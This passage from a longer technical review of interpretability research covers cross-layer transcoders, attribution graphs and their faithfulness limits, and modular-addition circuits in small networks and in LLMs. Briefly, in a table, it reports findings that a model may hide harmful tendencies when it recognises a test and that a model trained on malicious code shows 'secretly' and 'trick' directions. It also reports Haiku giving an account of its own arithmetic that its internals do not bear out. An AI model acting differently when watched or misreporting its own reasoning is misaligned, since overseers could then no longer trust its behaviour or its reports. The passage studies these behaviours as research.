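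The replacement brings a risk of its own, which is that an explanation can be right about the replacement and wrong about the original.

### Training the replacement

A sparse autoencoder can show what information a layer holds, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder instead reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the calculation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x is the residual stream, a the feature activations and ŷ the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, then

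$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The encoder weights determine what a feature responds to, and the decoder weights determine what it adds at each layer.

Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for using many features:

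$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c \cdot \|d_i\| \cdot a_i)$$

Here d is the vector of a feature's decoder weights across every layer it writes to, and ‖d‖ is the length of that vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making an active feature stronger soon adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating another one still adds to it. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder for a small 18-layer research model. It has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at a time.

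A cross-layer transcoder lets features write to several layers because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On a prompt to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1, which made the explanation much shorter.

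### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing the real MLPs' outputs with the predicted ones gives a replacement model that can run by itself, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore record the original model's attention patterns, which are the weights it gives to earlier tokens when processing each token, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the scale factors that keep the model's activations in range. They also add an error term equal to the difference between the real and predicted outputs. If an MLP's real output in some direction is 5.0 and the features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

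On that prompt, the corrected model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because even if they were useless, the error terms would supply the whole output and the match would still be exact.

With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely output tokens.

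Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and convert them into shares of each node's total input. Shares multiply along a path. If "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from Texas, and Texas gets 50% of its input from Dallas, that path carries 30%. With the shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

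$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine out of ten nodes. Then they label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts in which each one is active, and group features with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, and they call the process somewhat subjective.

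### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which feed a group that promotes saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes naming some capital, and this group also feeds the "Austin" group. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas features.

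The researchers tested the graph by changing groups of features in Haiku itself. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations.

| Change to Haiku | Effect expected from the graph | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" does not | As expected, and Haiku names other state capitals |
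| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" does not | As expected |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku no longer names a capital | Haiku continues with something else |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers inserted the California features from a prompt about Oakland. This is the most convincing result in the table, because damage to a network can easily spoil an answer but is unlikely to produce California's capital.

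Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that both use the same decoder weights, so when they inhibit a feature, the features it feeds directly are almost bound to respond as the graph indicates. Effects further along, especially on the output, are a better test of the graph.

The edits were also stronger than anything that happens in normal use. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places other than US states, they sometimes needed an even stronger edit. Such edits put the model in the kind of unnatural condition that Grant and colleagues warned about, although it is hard to see how a hidden route could produce the answer "Sacramento" by accident.

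Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases, and often rearranged the whole line to fit it. In the original couplet, the same edit at any other token had no effect. This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme ahead, but not that it always does, since the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

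### How well the replacement matches

Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the 18-layer model without error terms and compared its most likely next token with the original's. The two agreed on 50% of the tokens tested. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

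These figures concern activations and outputs. To test whether the graphs also describe the mechanism, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They then ranked the pairs of features by influence in the graph and by measured effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this correlation probably comes from the direct effects that are almost bound to agree.

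In a harder test, the researchers made the same small change in the corrected replacement and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of activations had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is the same direction and 0 is unrelated). The differences grew with every layer, and the changes diverged more in size than in direction. The larger transcoders did slightly worse than the smaller ones despite having lower reconstruction errors, so reproducing the activations more accurately did not make the replacement's mechanism more like the original's.

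Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and describe them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a typical sample.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because that word came after the earlier "Aunt".

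The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how Haiku identified option B, 1945, as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they matter. But how these features affect attention is still partly guesswork.

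Such a graph would also miss the role of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. It would connect "Mary" in the prompt to "Mary" in the output but omit how the model ruled out "John". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their intervention tests, so those tests could not reveal what the graphs left out.

Error terms are another gap, because they have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

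The graphs also include only active features, although an inactive feature can matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for which the declining features stay active.

Finally, the features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a person has to group several features together to represent "say during". The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, but they don't give a clear general picture either, because many of the largest ones connect features that are never active together.

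### A transcoder that memorises

It is easier to see how a close match can hide a different mechanism when the original is simple enough to know completely. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the layer needs two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

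When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, in which each number was either 0 or somewhere between −1 and 1, it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one list appear again and again in the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The original layer treats p like any other input and uses three active neurons, one for each 1. But the transcoder's training penalized every active feature, so it learned a special feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs all of p. It also adjusted the features for the first three numbers so they were no longer active on p. It therefore reproduced the layer's output with one active feature instead of three.

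Suppose the special feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that value to each of the first three outputs. For p, the activation is 1 and the outputs are 1, 1 and 1, which match the original. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, as long as its other features stay inactive. The transcoder's second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input, which they don't in the original.

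Anyone who saw only the transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorised p. This would be plausible for a language model, because language models memorise some of their training text. Olah found that these special features appear when the repetition and the pressure to use few features are strong enough together. In one experiment, they appeared when p made up 5% of the data.

His proposed remedy is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, the tables in this example are

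$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah adds a penalty, the sum of the squared differences between the tables, to the quantity that training reduces. In this example the penalty is 6, even though the outputs for p match exactly. A large model's full tables would take too much computation, but comparing how both layers' outputs change when the input is shifted in random directions gives an estimate of the penalty with far less.

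With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to produce the right Jacobian with features that are barely active and contribute almost nothing to the output. He adds that in a real model, part of the Jacobian may be a side effect of superposition that the transcoder shouldn't copy. He presents the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it. The penalty has worked on a layer whose mechanism was already known, which is a much easier case than Haiku.

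### Two steps that became one

Olah also points out that a single-layer transcoder can't depart far from the model's own computation, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every step. A cross-layer transcoder must still match every MLP output, but it has more freedom because a feature in an early layer can supply a later output directly, without using anything the model computed in between.

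At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that this can remove a real step from an explanation. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
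g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),
\end{aligned}$$

and the second layer computes

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. So i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but when training pushed it strongly enough to use few features, it used only eight, all in the first layer. Four each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled the cases where one of the pairs was equal. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and kept the second step.

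Setting e to 0 reveals the difference. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. In the original network, setting e to 0 changes i to 0. In the transcoder's circuit, nothing that leads to i depends on e, so we would expect i to stay 1.

The researchers attribute this to the training penalty, which uses the length of a feature's whole list of decoder weights. That length grows more slowly than the list does. A feature that writes to one layer with strength 1 has length 1, and one that writes to four layers with the same strength has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes the later results than when separate features represent the later steps.

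### Evidence from real language models

To see whether the same thing happens in practice, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small in the same way. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, on several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers, while in the other graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two transcoders, which may differ in other ways.

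One of the Gemma prompts came from the MIT licence, a standard software licence which the model has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these worked together with features for "sell" and related words. Suppressing the verb features made Gemma write "selling", and a similar edit worked on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and ran almost directly from the first layers to "sell", as if the model had only memorised the text.

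The edits are good evidence that the verb features affect what Gemma writes, even in text it can't have memorised. But nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence, so the researchers can't be sure which graph is more accurate. They accept that the cross-layer graph could be right and that the separate transcoders could have added steps Gemma doesn't use.

Some readers questioned how much the small network proves. One pointed out that a single layer could compute the same function and asked whether missing the middle step matters. The researchers replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solves the task, and the original takes two steps. Another reader said the example would be more convincing if the two models disagreed on new inputs, since a wrong circuit only matters if it leads to wrong predictions. This is easy to test. For a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, e is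 3 and i is 2, although c and d are equal. There is no particular reason for a lookup table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs to give 2.

The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but disagreed that it would settle the matter, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. That is true, but their own example contains a wrong prediction about the effect of setting e to 0. Researchers use these graphs to decide what to edit, so this error should concern even someone who cares only about predictions.

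They think the most promising remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder weights separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. They had not yet tried it. A reader who tried something similar on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models reported that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers.

The bias also makes some parts of the Dallas graph more trustworthy than others. The Haiku transcoder was trained with the same kind of penalty, which favours skipping steps, but the Texas step still appeared, and a test in Haiku itself then supported it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since the transcoder could produce it even if Haiku doesn't use one. In general, the presence of a step in a cross-layer graph is better evidence than its absence.

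### Circuit tracing in late 2026

Other groups have adopted the method, and the 2026 paper describes cross-layer transcoders as "emerging as general-purpose infrastructure" for the field. In one independent check, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to GPT-2 small and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that favour later years and adjust to the starting year.

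Goodfire's transcoder matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, and many of its features were easy to interpret. Some were active just before the larger numbers in a list, whether years, prices or percentages. But the most influential feature promoted roughly the same years regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire chose the features from the graph for 1711, which may be why they suit that year so well. A graph for one prompt can be useful but still give a poor idea of how the model handles the task in general.

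Later work from Anthropic uses a method that needs no replacement model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at some layer affects the final layer, averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, and converts the result into scores for output tokens. This gives one direction for each token, which represents the model's readiness to output that token at some point. Unlike the logit lens, the method accounts for changes in how the model stores information from layer to layer. It also needs no transcoder, so there is no risk of mistaking a transcoder's mechanism for the model's own. But it doesn't produce a circuit, and it can only name concepts that fit in a single token.

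The readings alone would be open to the same objections as the supposed scratchpad in latent reasoning models. For some of their claims, Gurnee and colleagues also edited the activations. They swapped the amounts of two directions, such as "Spanish" and "French", and left everything else unchanged. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes this edit being made while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the language was French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and named the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage instead, it kept writing in Spanish.

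The answer "French" is largely expected, because the method picks the direction for its tendency to make the model say that word. "Bonjour" and the franc are stronger evidence, since they show that other calculations use the same direction. The continued Spanish text shows that the edit didn't just push the model towards French in general.

The table lists some of the paper's claims with the kind of evidence that Gurnee and colleagues and the commentary describe for them.

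| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model uses its representation of a text's language to answer questions, but not to continue the text | Exchange of two directions |
| Complex reasoning depends on these representations more than fluent writing does | Removal of the strongest directions |
| Recognising a test can keep a model from showing harmful tendencies | Readings such as "fake", followed by removal |
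| Training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted improves its behaviour at other times | Training, followed by removal of the resulting directions, which undid most of the gain |
| The model notices a bug in code that it is reading | Readings |
| A model trained to write malicious code has hidden intentions | Readings such as "secretly" and "trick" |

The last two claims are plausible, but a word like "trick" could also appear because the model has recognised the kind of code involved, without intending to deceive anyone. Removing the direction and checking whether the model still writes the malicious code would help distinguish between these explanations.

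Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku, the models the claims are about, because they can't inspect those models' weights.

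## Modular addition and arithmetic in language models

Researchers can also start with a network small enough to understand directly, then check whether larger models work the same way. The best-known example is a transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 plus 80 gives 17. A clock works the same way modulo 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

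The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

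### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network turns each number into an angle. It represents the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 1 to a rotates the point by k/113 of a full turn, so adding 113 brings it back to where it started. A sum of 113 or more therefore lands on the same point as that sum minus 113.

To add two numbers, the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which it can get from those of the separate angles:

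$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(w(a+b)) &= \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\
\sin(w(a+b)) &= \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)
\end{aligned}$$

It then compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its output weights. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this for five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, and adds the results with some weights α:

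$$\mathrm{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Take 50 + 80 with k = 14. The number 50 turns the point by 14 × 50 = 700 steps, each 1/113 of a turn. After six full turns, 22 steps are left, or 70.1°. In the same way, 80 leaves 103 steps, or 328.1°. The cosines of these angles are 0.34 and 0.85, and the sines are 0.94 and −0.53. The identities give

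$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(w(a+b)) &= 0.34 \times 0.85 - 0.94 \times (-0.53) = 0.79\\
\sin(w(a+b)) &= 0.94 \times 0.85 + 0.34 \times (-0.53) = 0.62
\end{aligned}$$

which is the point at 38.2°, or 12 steps. The answer 17 has the same angle, because 14 × 17 = 238 is two full turns and 12 steps.

The table shows the scores of three candidates if all five frequencies have a weight of 1.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
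|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 25 would score almost as high as 17, because the two numbers are neighbours on that circle. They are far apart on some of the other circles, so the total separates them clearly.

### Evidence for the algorithm

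Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations. The weights that represent the input numbers contained six frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five, so counting frequencies in the input weights alone would have given one too many.

The researchers then examined the weights that turn MLP activations into scores. These weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations. A formula with a single frequency explained most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons.

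The researchers tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the calculation and measuring the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss is 0 for a network that is always certain of the right answer and about 4.73 for one that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
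| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. This is unusually good evidence, because the account correctly predicted which removals would matter. The network did slightly better with only the key frequencies, which suggests that the rest of its activity was mostly noise.

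The explanation also helped clarify grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the key frequencies, and how well it did without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions that need less weight. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok.

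Barez and colleagues describe later work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. This explanation predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. In one, ungrokking, a network reverts from the general solution to memorising. However, researchers can compute Nanda and colleagues' measures only once they know the finished mechanism, so they can use them to show when the circuit formed but could not have used them to predict when the jump would come.

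### The clock and the pizza

The method of adding angles is known as the Clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the architecture leads to a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in one of them, fixed the attention so that every token always received the same weight. This network also learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but it calculated the sum from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

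An ordinary clock face shows how this works. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 o'clock. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one straight line, which runs through the centre from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore add two numbers by finding the line nearest to their midpoint, which divides the face into slices like those of a pizza. In symbols, the midpoint is

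$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right)$$

and the score of a candidate is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, it can use these values to get from half the combined angle to the full angle.

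The extra factor in the score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which makes the method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network reduces the problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

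When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock algorithm could have considered 75% a reasonable fit and attributed the rest to noise.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different strengths between fixed and normal. As attention became stronger, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither. Among networks that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The researchers defined circles strictly and varied attention well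 outside its usual range, so these percentages are weak evidence about standard transformers. But they show that a network's algorithm cannot be inferred from its perfect accuracy on modular addition.

The number of algorithms also depends on the level of description. In a 2025 paper cited by *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Gavin McCracken and colleagues claim to have found a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition. Two networks can use broadly the same algorithm and still respond differently to an edit, as the Clock and Pizza networks do.

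The waves appear repeatedly in small networks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer looks up the values of variables before adding them modulo N, and its MLP neurons closely follow the same kind of cosine formula. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. For each language, keeping five wave components of the MLP activations preserved the solution, and the models needed those components to perform well. The researchers did not expect the same waves when a model picks the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on order, not on a modular sum.

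### Rules of thumb in larger models

Language models learn ordinary arithmetic, in which 50 + 80 is 130, from text that is mostly about other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They used activation patching on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the models' performance.

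Many of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the inputs fall in particular ranges. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B into such types. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Each rule slightly favours some answers, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

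To test this, they switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on problems that didn't. They also chose neurons for each problem based only on which rules should apply to it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons.

The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types themselves after looking at activation patterns. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between its strongest inputs and the inputs that fit the rule exceeded 60%, so the labels are approximate. On average, more neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so a lack of applicable neurons doesn't explain the errors. In total, though, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the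 problems the model got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that each model represents a number a by roughly

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

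This describes a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while it moves along a line. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Positions on all four circles repeat after 100, so 95 and 195 differ only in their position along the line.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers took the representation of a from one sum, reduced it to the nine numbers of the fitted helix, and patched the result into another sum. This raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activations and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix did less well on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply a by 1.5, the helix raised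 the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the directions of greatest variation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a form of the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores. The evidence for the helices is good, but the evidence for how the MLPs combine them is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark assume that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in the one-layer network either. If GPT-J computed the identities exactly, it would also be hard to explain why it gets only 80.5% of these sums right.

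The two papers analyse some of the same models, and their findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's input varies with a + b, repeating every 10 and peaking when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as a rule that promotes answers ending in 5, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading one circle of the helix. A neuron with a period of 100 would similarly look like a rule about ranges. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with fitted formulas of this kind, the model performed about 75% as well. So the helix explains much of what these neurons do, but rules that don't fit it may also play a part.

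### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show two paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer, which the technology site TechSpot gives as about 92. The other deals with the last digits. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. The method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

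The path for the last digits adds modulo 10, the same kind of task as the small network's. But Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a lookup table, with separate features for different pairs of digits, rather than a rotation. The lookup table may be an artifact of the method, because cross-layer transcoders can produce one even when the original network calculates in steps.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph shows no such step, probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Its explanation is a good description of how people add, but it isn't evidence about what happened inside the model. In the earlier finding, deleting a supposed "carry" variable from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect, which also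 suggests that language models can add without carrying.

### Which parts of the small network's algorithm carried over

The table compares the one-layer network with the language models.

| In the one-layer network | In language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers are points on circles | Also true, but with a line as well |
| The periods have no meaning for people | The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers |
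| Attention brings the numbers together and the MLP combines them | Also true, over many layers |
| The network forms the angle of a + b | GPT-J forms a helix for a + b, by an unknown calculation |
| Five frequencies explain nearly everything | The helix explains much of the calculation, but not all of it |

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports wave patterns in the number representations of every kind of language model it examined. But only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method produced representations in which linear boundaries separate the numbers into groups. Finding waves in a model is therefore weak evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm. In models trained only to add, whether the waves appeared at all depended on how the tokenizer split numbers.

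*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. To find the month eight months after October, it would add 10 and 8 to get 18, and then work out that 18 stands for June. Someone who had studied only the one-layer network, which was trained on this kind of problem, would wrongly expect Llama to use a circle with 12 positions for months.

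A mechanism can also be limited to one way of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work on a set of attention connections that brings the numbers in a sum to the last token. These connections were not enough for word problems or code.

### The argument against toy models

The mixed record in arithmetic bears on a general objection to research on small networks, or toy models. It has three steps:

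1. People can fully understand a network only if it does something narrow.
2. The behaviour they most want to explain, such as deception or long-term planning, appears only in capable models.
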